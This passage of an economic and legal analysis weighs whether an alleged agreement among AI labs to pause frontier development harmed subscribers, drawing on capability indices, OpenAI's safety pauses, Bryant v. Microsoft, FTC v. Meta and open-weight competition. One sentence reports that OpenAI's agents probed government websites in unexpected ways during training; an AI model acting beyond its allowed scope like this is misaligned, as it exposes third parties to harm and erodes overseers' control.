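So far, measures of AI progress do not show a slowdown. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI ability into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On November 9, just over eight weeks after the alleged agreement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 and beat the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take about four months. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, noted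 that the new score was above the earlier trend.

METR reported on November 20 that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth in a year, up from eightfold in its earlier estimate.

The Remote Labor Index probably comes closest to measuring what customers pay for. It is the share of real freelance projects on which an AI system's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best system scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In its announcement of Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for the new model and about 21 percent for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

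These results weigh against any measurable harm to date. A plaintiff would normally try to prove a delay by showing a break in the trend, but the only visible break is upward. Subscribers also already have the new models, so they cannot claim that the companies withheld them for long.

But the trend only describes past progress, and without an agreement, competition might have beaten it by more. Over two months, the old rate would add 2.3 points to the Epoch index. If labs added 4 points under the agreement but would have added 5 without it, progress would be well above trend and subscribers would still be about 12 days behind. There is reason to expect faster progress without an agreement, since the labs now use AI for a growing share of their research.

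The tests may also have come too early. Developers had probably done much of the work on the November models before September 12, so these models could reveal a delayed release but not much about slower training. METR's doubling time covers many models over a longer period, so eight weeks of slower work would barely change it. A small delay will be hard to detect even later, because one month of progress adds a little over a point to the Epoch index, and a single release has just raised the record by five points.

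A dollar figure would also require a rate for converting index points into dollars. In the illustration, a year's progress is worth $5 a month to a subscriber, so each of the year's 14 index points would be worth about 36 cents a month. No study has estimated the real rate, and it may not be constant or the same for every subscriber.

### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI slowed down at least three times in the summer and fall of 2026, and it gave reasons unrelated to its rivals. On August 7 it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its safety policy required (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

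Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this later stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work. According to Liu's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Altman added that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon but that the pause would affect later ones.

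OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company resumed in October with tighter security and no internet access for frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

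The September pause began about two weeks after the alleged agreement, so both would affect OpenAI's models at nearly the same time. If a model that OpenAI had planned for early 2027 comes out in the spring, the test scores will show a gap but not its cause. Altman's remark also implies that the August pause will affect releases months later, including some whose delays the subscribers would like to attribute to the agreement.

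Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic or Google would not solve the problem, because the subscribers accuse all three of joining the same agreement. Economists often measure an event's effect this way, but the method requires a similar company that the event did not affect.

Some of OpenAI's slowdown may be permanent. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. It would presumably have used the system without an agreement, so an expert should include the resulting slowdown in the but-for world.

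The subscribers could reply that the August pauses were not independent either, since they allege that a working group existed from July. The dates of OpenAI's internal decisions would help settle this. If the largest training run stayed on hold after OpenAI's engineers had declared it safe, the extra weeks would be some of the subscribers' best evidence of harm.

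## Price effects on access: Bryant v. Microsoft (2025)

The estimates of what a delayed model costs subscribers assume that prices stay the same, but a pause could raise or lower them. The closest court case is *Bryant v. Microsoft*, in which ChatGPT subscribers say a shortage of computing capacity made them pay too much and receive too little. The case concerns a supply contract, and the judge has dismissed the antitrust claim. But unlike the *Buist* plaintiffs, the subscribers could point to a date when the alleged restriction eased and an 80 percent price cut on the same day.

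### The alleged restriction

The law firm Bathaee Dunne filed its *Class Action Complaint* (2025) for eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers in the same federal trial court as *Buist*. ChatGPT runs on large numbers of specialized chips, which OpenAI had agreed to rent only from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, according to the complaint. Microsoft also sells a rival chatbot, Copilot. The subscribers allege that Microsoft rationed OpenAI's computing capacity while preparing Copilot, which raised ChatGPT's prices and lowered its quality. They asked for triple damages and an injunction that could make Microsoft sell or separate its generative AI business, according to Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025).

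The plaintiffs define the market as consumer generative AI in the United States and count ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity, Grok and DeepSeek as competitors. They exclude open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because most home computers cannot run a frontier model and the models that do fit are slow and accept shorter inputs. They also argue that overseas data centers respond too slowly to compete, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, started a price war in America.

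Their July 2025 estimate of market share gives ChatGPT 83 percent and Copilot 5 percent, while their August estimate gives them 60 and 14. The market is highly concentrated either way, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 6,917 or 4,084. The difference matters more for the theory that Microsoft wanted to push people toward Copilot. If people who left ChatGPT spread across its rivals in proportion to their shares, about a quarter would choose Copilot on the July figures and more than a third on the August ones.

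### Comparing OpenAI's prices with its rivals'

AI companies charge software developers by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. The subscribers rely heavily on these prices, although they pay a flat monthly fee.

| Model | Developer | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-pro, March 2025 | OpenAI | $150 | $600 |
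| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, March 2025 | Anthropic | $3 | $15 |
| o3-mini, March 2025 | OpenAI | $1.10 | $4.40 |
| R1, March 2025 | DeepSeek | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, March 2025 | Google | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| o3, before June 10, 2025 | OpenAI | $10 | $40 |
| o3, from June 10, 2025 | OpenAI | $2 | $8 |

The subscribers say that OpenAI charged 136 to 200 times as much as its competitors for equivalent models. The 136 figure comes from a YouTube video by Theo Browne, who divided o1-pro's $150 by $1.10. But $1.10 was the price of o3-mini, another OpenAI model, which Browne thought was the better of the two. The comparison therefore shows that OpenAI could sell a capable model cheaply while the alleged restriction was still in force.

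o3-mini still cost twice as much per token as DeepSeek's R1. The subscribers add that the gap was really wider, because o3-mini generates many more tokens on its highest setting. This is a fair point about token prices in general. An expert who compares a pausing lab with an outsider should look at what each charges to complete the same task to the same standard.

### The price cut of June 2025

On June 10, 2025, Reuters reported that OpenAI would rent computing capacity from Google. The same day, Altman announced that o3 would cost 80 percent less. The subscribers call this a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that works like a test. They also point out that OpenAI released a coding model, a new video generator and GPT-5 over the next few months.

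A plaintiff in a pause case would want this kind of evidence because the product stays the same. Customers could buy o3 on both June 9 and June 11, so nobody has to estimate what a better model would have been worth. If AI labs ended a pause on a known date, an expert could track the prices of the models already on sale. Comparing those prices with those of developers outside the agreement would help remove price changes that affected the whole market.

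In *Bryant*, however, the cut could have other causes. OpenAI said at the time that it had made the software that runs o3 more efficient. Competition had also increased since DeepSeek released R1 in January. Google priced Gemini 2.0 Flash below R1 in February, and OpenAI cut some prices that month too, well before the Google deal.

Prices for a given level of AI capability were also falling quickly. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), found that the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. o3 had been on sale for about eight weeks before its $8 price cut. At the median rate, a $10 price would fall to about $5.50 in that time, so the trend could account for more than half of the cut. The rest might come from the Google deal, the better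 software or both. This split is very rough, because prices tend to fall in jumps.

The dates support the subscribers' account less clearly than the subscribers suggest. One of Reuters' sources said that the companies had finalized the deal in May, and Microsoft had announced in January that it would let OpenAI look elsewhere for new capacity if Microsoft chose not to supply it. OpenAI might have cut its price because it expected more capacity soon, but showing that would require internal documents.

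A bigger problem is that the March price comparisons and the June price cut both came after the period covered by the proposed damages class, which includes people who bought subscriptions between November 30, 2022, and February 1, 2025. They are weak evidence of what prices would have been under competition in 2023, before DeepSeek entered the American market. A second proposed class, which seeks restitution under California law, runs until June 10, 2025.

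The subscription price didn't change either. Eight of the eleven plaintiffs were still subscribing when they sued, and each paid about $20 a month, the same as in 2023. The plaintiffs compare their loss to "shrinkflation", in which a package holds less for the same price. They argue that when capacity is short, OpenAI raises the price per token for developers and gives subscribers slower answers, smaller models or tighter limits.

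The subscribers give some good examples of shortages limiting access to OpenAI's products. In October 2024 Altman blamed a lack of computing capacity for product delays, including to a feature that would let ChatGPT's voice mode see through a phone's camera. In February 2025 OpenAI at first offered GPT-4.5 only to people on its $200 plan, and in March it limited how many images people could create. Altman blamed a chip shortage both times. But the subscribers also say that advanced chips were scarce throughout the industry, and ChatGPT's paid subscribers rose from 5.8 million to 15.5 million in 2024, so OpenAI might have run short of computing capacity even if it had been free to use any supplier.

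### Microsoft's answer and the ruling

Microsoft argued that the theory "makes no economic sense", as MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI move to dismiss US antitrust claims* (2025) reports. Microsoft described the supposed scheme as an ordinary, well-publicized collaboration. The subscribers' own figures give the economic argument some support. The subscribers say Microsoft collected 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, so it would lose $4 a month, plus payments for computing, whenever someone canceled a $20 subscription. It would gain only if enough of those people bought Copilot, or if it could charge more for Copilot. The subscribers answer that Microsoft gave up long-term profits from OpenAI so that ChatGPT would not outgrow Microsoft's own product.

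The incentive to pause is easier to understand, because labs that slow down together can save money on training with less risk of losing customers to one another.

Microsoft also accused the subscribers of trying to avoid an arbitration clause in OpenAI's user terms (Riley, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*, 2025). The subscribers replied that Microsoft had no right to force them into arbitration (Koenig, *ChatGPT Users Say Microsoft Can't Duck Antitrust Suit*, 2026). At a hearing in April 2026, Microsoft called their injury indirect and speculative, and Judge P. Casey Pitts questioned the arbitration argument (Miller, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*, 2026).

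The judge has since refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. So no jury has weighed the price evidence. The *Buist* subscribers' claim is more direct in one respect, because they pay the companies they are suing. The *Bryant* plaintiffs paid OpenAI but sued its supplier, Microsoft. The arbitration ruling may not help the *Buist* subscribers much, though, because Microsoft was trying to use another company's contract, while OpenAI, a defendant in *Buist*, could rely on its own.

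Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in April 2026, which let OpenAI seek deals with other cloud companies such as Amazon (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026). Economists can also study this change. If OpenAI's prices fell faster than those of comparable rivals afterward, the subscribers' account of 2025 would be more plausible.

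### How a pause could keep prices high

The best model can become more expensive while a fixed level of capability becomes cheaper. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens when OpenAI launched it in 2023, and o1-pro cost $150 two years later. Yet Cottier and colleagues found that the price of matching GPT-4's original score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about 40-fold a year.

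Much of that fall comes from new models. Developers learn to get the same performance from a smaller model, which costs less to run, and then sell the older one at a discount or retire it. If new models stop coming, people who are happy with today's capabilities may still miss out on a price cut.

Suppose a company spends $1,000 a month on AI to sort customer emails, and competition would reduce the cost of that work tenfold over a year. After six months, the company would be paying about $316 a month. If a pause blocks new models and better software alone reduces costs threefold a year, it would instead be paying about $577 a month, $261 more than without the pause. The company would bear this loss even though it never wanted a more capable model. The *Buist* class would not cover the loss if the company pays by the token instead of subscribing.

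The effect on prices could depend heavily on the agreement's wording. If it limited only how capable new models may be, labs could still train smaller models that match existing ones, so prices could continue to fall. A halt to all large training runs would also block some of those cheaper models.

Labs may also feel less pressure to discount during a pause. When R1 came out, OpenAI and Google responded within weeks with cheaper models or lower prices. A pause would prevent some surprises like this, but not those from outsiders such as DeepSeek. Labs might also have less reason to sell at a loss. The *Bryant* subscribers quote an article in The Economist that says OpenAI lost perhaps $5 billion on sales of $3.7 billion in 2024. Investors may tolerate such losses while a company races to win customers for the next generation of products, but less so once the race slows.

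### Using training computers to serve customers

The argument that a pause would lower prices is that labs could use the training computers it leaves idle to serve customers. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, this shift would let labs handle about 2.7 times as much use. The subscribers in *Bryant* describe the same mechanism in reverse, saying that too little capacity led to tighter limits and that more capacity ended them.

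How far prices would fall depends on the elasticity of demand. Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng estimate in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that the short-run elasticity for language models is just above one, so a 10 percent price cut increases use by a little more than 10 percent. They describe the estimate as preliminary.

With a constant elasticity of 1.1, labs would have to cut prices by 59 percent to sell all the extra capacity. Their revenue would rise by only 9 percent, which might not cover the additional electricity and other running costs. With an elasticity of 2, a 39 percent price cut would be enough, and revenue would rise by 64 percent. The long-run elasticity could well be higher than the short-run one, because companies need time to build software that uses cheaper AI.

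If demand is as unresponsive as the lower figure suggests, labs that acted together would have little reason to sell all their spare capacity. They could rent it to others, buy fewer chips or use it for safety research. A lab setting its own prices has more to gain from a discount, which also attracts its rivals' customers. Whether subscribers benefit therefore depends heavily on whether the labs keep competing on price during the pause.

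If no lab can offer a much better model next month, customers have more reason to choose the cheapest one, so a pause might push labs to cut prices. This holds only if the products are close substitutes. If programmers prefer Claude and a pause preserves its lead in coding, Anthropic has no need to match the price of a cheaper chatbot.

Subscribers would probably see looser usage limits before a lower monthly price, because a lab can easily tighten limits again when training resumes. An expert should treat these limits as part of the price. Customers have already sued over them. According to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*, a magistrate judge trimmed the claims in a proposed class action over how Anthropic advertised the usage included in its most expensive Claude plans, but let the case proceed. Looser limits don't benefit subscribers who never reach them,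 so an expert would also need records of how often subscribers do.

### What a flat $20 price can hide

Suppose a lab's $20 subscription handles 100 tasks a month well enough for a customer to use the results. Before the pause, the lab expected to release a model in July that would raise this to 125 tasks at the same price. The pause delays the model until January.

From July, the customer pays 20 cents a task instead of 16 cents. The quality-adjusted price is:

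Price paid × (tasks competition would have delivered ÷ tasks actually delivered) = $20 × (125 ÷ 100) = $25

The overpayment is a little smaller than the $5 gap between this figure and the bill. At the competitive rate of 16 cents a task, the 100 tasks the customer actually got should have cost $16, so they overpaid by $4 a month. Over six months, that comes to $24 per customer, or $1.2 billion for 50 million subscribers.

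Spare computing capacity could reduce this considerably, as the table shows. In every row, competition would have delivered 125 tasks for $20.

| What happens during the pause | Monthly price | Tasks delivered | Quality-adjusted price | Overpayment per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | $20 | 100 | $25.00 | $4.00 |
| The lab loosens usage limits | $20 | 115 | $21.74 | $1.60 |
| The lab cuts the subscription price | $17 | 100 | $21.25 | $1.00 |
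| The lab tightens usage limits | $20 | 90 | $27.78 | $5.60 |

The result also depends on the forecast. If the July model would have handled only 110 tasks, the overpayment in the first row falls from $4 to $1.82. Labs often miss their targets, so an expert should check how accurate earlier forecasts were. Counting tasks also treats them as equally valuable, but the extra 25 might be the hardest and most useful ones, or ones the customer would never attempt.

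An expert could instead measure how much more the customer would have valued the better model, as in the earlier estimates of delay. But adding that amount to the $4 would count the same missing improvement twice.

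## Whether open-weight and Chinese models defeat market power: FTC v. Meta and DeepSeek (2025)

A pause also harms subscribers less if they can switch to a developer that keeps going. In *FTC v. Meta*, a federal judge in Washington had to decide a similar question, whether TikTok had become a good enough substitute for Facebook and Instagram to limit Meta's market power. The FTC lost in November 2025, largely because Meta could show where people went when an app became costly or unavailable. AI had its own unplanned test of switching in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with OpenAI's best at a small fraction of the price.

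### Why Meta's power had to exist in 2025

The FTC sued Meta in 2020, accusing it of protecting a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It argued that Facebook and Instagram were in a market for keeping up with friends and family, where they competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe.

After the trial, the FTC argued that it could get an injunction if Meta had broken the law in the past and the harm was continuing. Judge James Boasberg disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The FTC's statute lets it sue a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Meta could be violating the ban on monopolization only if it currently had monopoly power, so the FTC had to prove that it did.

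This mattered because the apps had changed. By 2025 Americans spent only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time looking at content from friends. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos, many of them from strangers. The judge's opinions in 2021 and 2022 had not mentioned TikTok. He accepted that a separate market for keeping up with friends might have existed when the FTC sued, but it no longer did.

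An FTC case against an AI pause could fail in the same way if outsiders caught up with the pausing labs before the trial. Delay would matter less to subscribers seeking damages, because they can claim for a past period in which the labs had market power. A plaintiff challenging an agreement among rivals also needs to show only market power, which the judge described as a far lower bar than monopoly power, and can count the pausing labs together.

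The judge also rejected the FTC's direct evidence. The FTC said Meta had raised its quality-adjusted price by showing more ads and neglecting content from friends, but the judge found that the apps had steadily improved. He accepted that they might still be worse than they would have been with more competition, but called direct proof of this "elusive". AI labs would surely cite this passage, since their models will probably keep improving during a slowdown.

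### Where Facebook's users went

Economist John List, Meta's expert, ran what the judge considered the best single test of substitution. He recruited 6,000 people and tracked their phone use for four weeks. For the next four weeks, he paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those he paid reduced their time on the app by about two-thirds.

People who cut back on Facebook moved the most time to YouTube, followed by Instagram and TikTok. But people already spent a lot of time on YouTube, so List also compared each app's share of the freed time with its share of their time before the experiment. Among people who cut back on Instagram, TikTok's share of the freed time was 2.7 times its earlier share, YouTube's was 2.5 times and Facebook's was 2.4 times. Snapchat, supposedly a much closer competitor than TikTok, came fourth at 2.1 times.

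The judge also considered several occasions when an app became unavailable:

| Event | What users did |
|---|---|
| India banned TikTok in 2020 | After nine months, time on Facebook was up more than 60% and time on Instagram 150%. In a comparison group built from other countries, Facebook was flat and Instagram was up about 25%. |
| TikTok went offline in the US for half a day in January 2025 | Instagram use rose 58–72% and Facebook use 10–12%. |
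| Meta's apps went offline for several hours in October 2021 | TikTok gained the most time, then YouTube. Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok. |
| YouTube went offline for 90 minutes in 2018 | Time on Facebook rose 7%. |

The judge acknowledged that none of this shows what would happen if Meta made its apps 5 percent worse. People who switch when an app disappears may tolerate a slightly worse one. He relied on the size and consistency of the effects, and on Meta's reaction to them. Meta spent about $4 billion in 2024 on Reels, the short videos it had introduced to compete with TikTok.

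With TikTok and YouTube in the market, Meta had about 30 percent of users' time. Without YouTube, it had 54 percent by the FTC expert's measure, which was still too little for a monopoly.

The FTC also raised the "Cellophane fallacy", named after a 1956 Supreme Court case about the wrapping material. A monopolist raises its price until customers start to leave, so at that price even poor substitutes look like strong competitors. The judge was not very worried about this in Meta's case, partly because outages remove a product. The fallacy could be a serious problem in a pause case. If an expert runs an experiment a year into a pause, subscribers may be eager to switch because the labs have held back their products.

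The FTC appealed on January 20, 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which supports stronger enforcement, told the appeals court that the judge had given Meta's experiments decisive weight and asked for a proper analysis of the market. Economists also urged the court to overturn the ruling (*Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal*), while the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported Meta. The FTC was still pursuing its appeal in October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

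### What DeepSeek's release changed

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, on January 20, 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering, and OpenAI had released a preview of its first, o1, only four months earlier. R1 rivaled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Within a week, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and the chipmaker Nvidia had lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day.

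OpenAI responded quickly. Altman wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and promised to bring forward some releases. On January 31 OpenAI released o3-mini, giving free users a reasoning model for the first time. People on the $20 plan could send it 150 messages a day, three times the limit for the model it replaced. The plan's price stayed the same, so its quality-adjusted price fell.

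Like Meta's spending on Reels, this is evidence that an outsider can force a leading company to improve. But OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December and already planned to release it around the end of January, so the release was not entirely a response to DeepSeek.

Few customers seem to have left OpenAI for DeepSeek. OpenAI reported 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and 400 million in February 2025. It might have grown faster without DeepSeek, but its users did not leave in large numbers, as TikTok's did when India banned the app. One reason may be that OpenAI kept improving. An outsider that catches up during a pause could then lead for months, giving customers a better reason to switch.

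### How far behind the outsiders are

The capability lag is the time by which one group of models trails the best available. To measure it for open-weight models, Epoch AI took the best one available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three months in Epoch AI's previous study.

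That test favors open-weight models, because a model counts as having caught up even when its estimated score is still somewhat lower. If it has to score higher, the lag rises to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch index, or about seven months of progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus on public ones, and that leading labs don't always release their best models.

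Other measurements from 2026 range more widely:

- Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking.
- Epoch AI's researchers estimated a lag of six to seven months in the same field in October, and about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly from photos.
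- The Chinese company Moonshot AI took 93 days to match an earlier American model with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index.
- Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind because of limited access to chips and a crackdown on copying, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

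A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in what models can do. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) described Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, as the best open-weight model in July. Yet K3 scored 32.2 percent in British and American government tests of hacking ability, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Most subscribers don't buy a chatbot to hack computers, but the result suggests an expert should measure the lag separately for each kind of work.

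The lag also varies. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a cycle in which a leading lab jumps ahead with a new technique and others then learn to copy it. The time open-weight models take to catch up with the first closed model has halved with each generation. A pause that begins just after such a jump would leave customers with fewer alternatives than one that begins a few months later.

### Who actually switches

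In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue (2025) compared the use of open and closed models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies. Closed models handled about 80 percent of the text, although they cost six times as much on average and performed only modestly better. Developers often chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored higher on tests. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching in those cases would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025.

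A customer who ignores a 500 percent price difference seems unlikely to leave over a 5 percent increase. This is good evidence that the leading labs have some market power. But the tests may miss qualities that customers care about, such as reliability. A price increase can also be unprofitable even if most customers stay, so an expert needs to know about the customers closest to leaving and can learn little about them from averages.

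In *Demand for LLMs*, Andrey Fradkin (2025) also used OpenRouter data to study what happened when new models came out. New models typically gained users fast and leveled off within weeks. Some attracted new business, while others took business from existing models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, mostly replaced its predecessor. Many apps also used several models at once, so they could shift work to an outsider without canceling anything. As in *Meta*, losing some of a customer's business may be enough to restrain a seller.

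Open-weight models have grown since then, at least on OpenRouter, whose own researchers put them at about a third of use on the service by late 2025. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cautions that most Claude users probably don't use it through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that open-weight models had only 11 percent of the business market in 2025, down from 19 percent a year earlier.

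### When a model disappears

The AI industry has had outages and bans too, but nobody has studied them as closely as Meta's experts studied TikTok. Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI block ChatGPT there for four weeks in the spring of 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose, as did use of software that hides a user's location.

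Many Italians apparently preferred evading the ban to using something else. They had few good alternatives in 2023, so the result might be quite different today.

When ChatGPT went down in June 2024, Claude and the search service Perplexity had trouble the same morning. TechCrunch suggested that ChatGPT's users might have overwhelmed both services. If so, people were willing to switch, but the substitutes didn't have enough computing capacity to serve them.

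Some users also resist replacements that are supposed to be better. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days after complaints. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, only 0.1 percent of users were choosing it each day. The protesters cared a great deal about one model, but they were too few to affect the price of a subscription.

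A version of List's experiment would be more useful than any of these episodes. An economist could pay subscribers for every hour they cut from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and then track what they did instead. The important measures in a case like *Buist* are how much they would use Meta's models, DeepSeek or Kimi, and how much they would stop using AI. Paying people to cut back only on ChatGPT would mostly show how they choose among the four defendants.

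### What stops customers from switching

Governments have restricted some Chinese services on security grounds. In early 2025 Italy blocked DeepSeek's app, Australia and Taiwan banned it from government systems, and Texas banned it from state employees' devices. A company can avoid sending data to China by running the downloaded model on American computers. Microsoft offered R1 through its own cloud nine days after its release. Running the model in America does not help a customer who distrusts the model itself, or whose contracts forbid Chinese software.

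Business customers may also have committed to spending a certain amount with one lab, or have built and tested their software around its model, so a six-month pause could end before they finish switching. Individuals who pay for a chatbot by the month can leave much more easily. An expert might therefore find that the labs have market power over businesses but not individuals, or the reverse if businesses already use several models.

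Open-weight models are free to download, but running them costs money. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each don't fit in the memory of a standard server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Most customers therefore rent access from a company that runs the model for them. DeepSeek had to stop selling new credit to developers for almost three weeks in February 2025 because it was short of servers. Models small enough to run on a good home computer lag the frontier by up to a year, according to Epoch AI, so they are a much weaker substitute.

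Some companies that rent out open-weight models are not independent of the pausing labs. Google, for example, runs one of the largest clouds. It could charge more for the chips that outsiders need, although customers could still switch to other clouds. A pause might also help outsiders if the labs rent out the computers they no longer use for training.

### Rivals that learn from the frontier

Developers outside the agreement could also slow down when the leaders pause, because many of them train their models partly on the answers of better models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude.

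Epoch AI estimates that distillation might let a developer reach similar capabilities with several times less computing power. That would help the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu, which together spent less than a tenth as much on computing as Anthropic in 2025. But Epoch AI doubts that distillation and other shortcuts can make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

Distillation helps outsiders catch up to the model they are learning from, but not surpass it. If the leading labs stop improving, outsiders could soon match them and then have to rely on their own research. DeepSeek has made important technical advances, so outsiders' progress would not necessarily stop, but it might slow. If a lab finished a new model and used it only internally, outsiders would be unable to distill it and customers would be unable to use it.

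Beijing could also restrict the supply of China's models. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The rules would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use it through a website or app. They would exempt technology already public through open-source releases, and open-source exports would have a simpler licensing process. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely.

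An American company could therefore keep using a Chinese model it has already downloaded. But only future versions would improve on the models the pausing labs already sell, and those versions might need a license. An expert who assumes that Chinese developers will keep releasing open-weight models at the present rate should allow for the chance that they won't. Some may also stop for business reasons. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba, a major Chinese supplier of these models, has been moving toward closed releases.

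### An American or a worldwide market

Both sides in *Meta* agreed that the geographic market was the United States. The parties to an AI case probably wouldn't, because the defendants would want to count Chinese labs in full. The Supreme Court held in *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961) that the market is the area where the seller operates and where buyers "can practicably turn for supplies". Americans can turn to a model made in Hangzhou if its developer, or an American cloud company, offers it to them.

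An American market can include foreign companies. It would count DeepSeek's and Moonshot's sales to Americans and American companies' use of their downloaded models, but not their sales in China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so including Chinese customers would make the defendants' market shares look smaller without giving Americans more choices. A national market also makes sense if labs can charge Americans more than others, since Americans can't easily buy a cheaper foreign subscription.

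The case for a worldwide market is stronger when the plaintiff alleges harm to research, as in the truck transmission case. An improvement made in China can reach Americans within days if the developer publishes it, but only if Beijing permits the release and American customers are allowed to use it. A court could reasonably choose a worldwide market for research and an American one for subscriptions.

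Market shares are particularly hard to interpret for open-weight models. People who run them on their own computers leave no sales records, so sales data may understate their use. Revenue shares also understate the use of cheap models. If an outsider handles 20 percent of the work at a sixth of the leaders' price, it gets only 4 percent of the revenue.

### How many customers the labs can afford to lose

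Critical loss is the share of sales at which a price increase stops being profitable. It depends on the size of the increase and on the margin, which is the part of the price left after the cost of serving the customer:

Critical loss = price increase ÷ (price increase + margin)

Suppose a lab charges $20 a month and spends $8 to serve each subscriber, for a margin of $12, or 60 percent. With 1,000 subscribers it makes $12,000. If it raises the price by 5 percent, to $21, it makes $13 per subscriber and needs only about 923 subscribers to earn the same amount. The critical loss is 5 ÷ (5 + 60), or 7.7 percent. If the four *Buist* defendants all raised their prices by 5 percent and lost more than 7.7 percent of their sales to outsiders, the market would have to include at least some of those outsiders.

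Losing one customer in thirteen is quite plausible, which seems to favor the labs. But Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro (2003), in *Critical Loss*, pointed out that a high margin suggests customers are reluctant to leave. If a lab has already chosen its most profitable price, a 60 percent margin implies that a further 5 percent increase would lose it about 8.3 percent of its sales, because if the loss were smaller, the lab would already have charged more.

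Some of those customers would switch to the other three defendants, so a single owner of all four labs would keep them. If more than 7.7 percent of the departing customers switched this way, the group's loss would fall below the critical level and the four labs would form a market by themselves. That seems very likely, because programmers who leave ChatGPT often try Claude.

The labs could reasonably reply that young companies often keep prices low to win customers for later, so their margins may not show how loyal those customers are. An expert would then need direct evidence of switching, like the evidence Meta presented.

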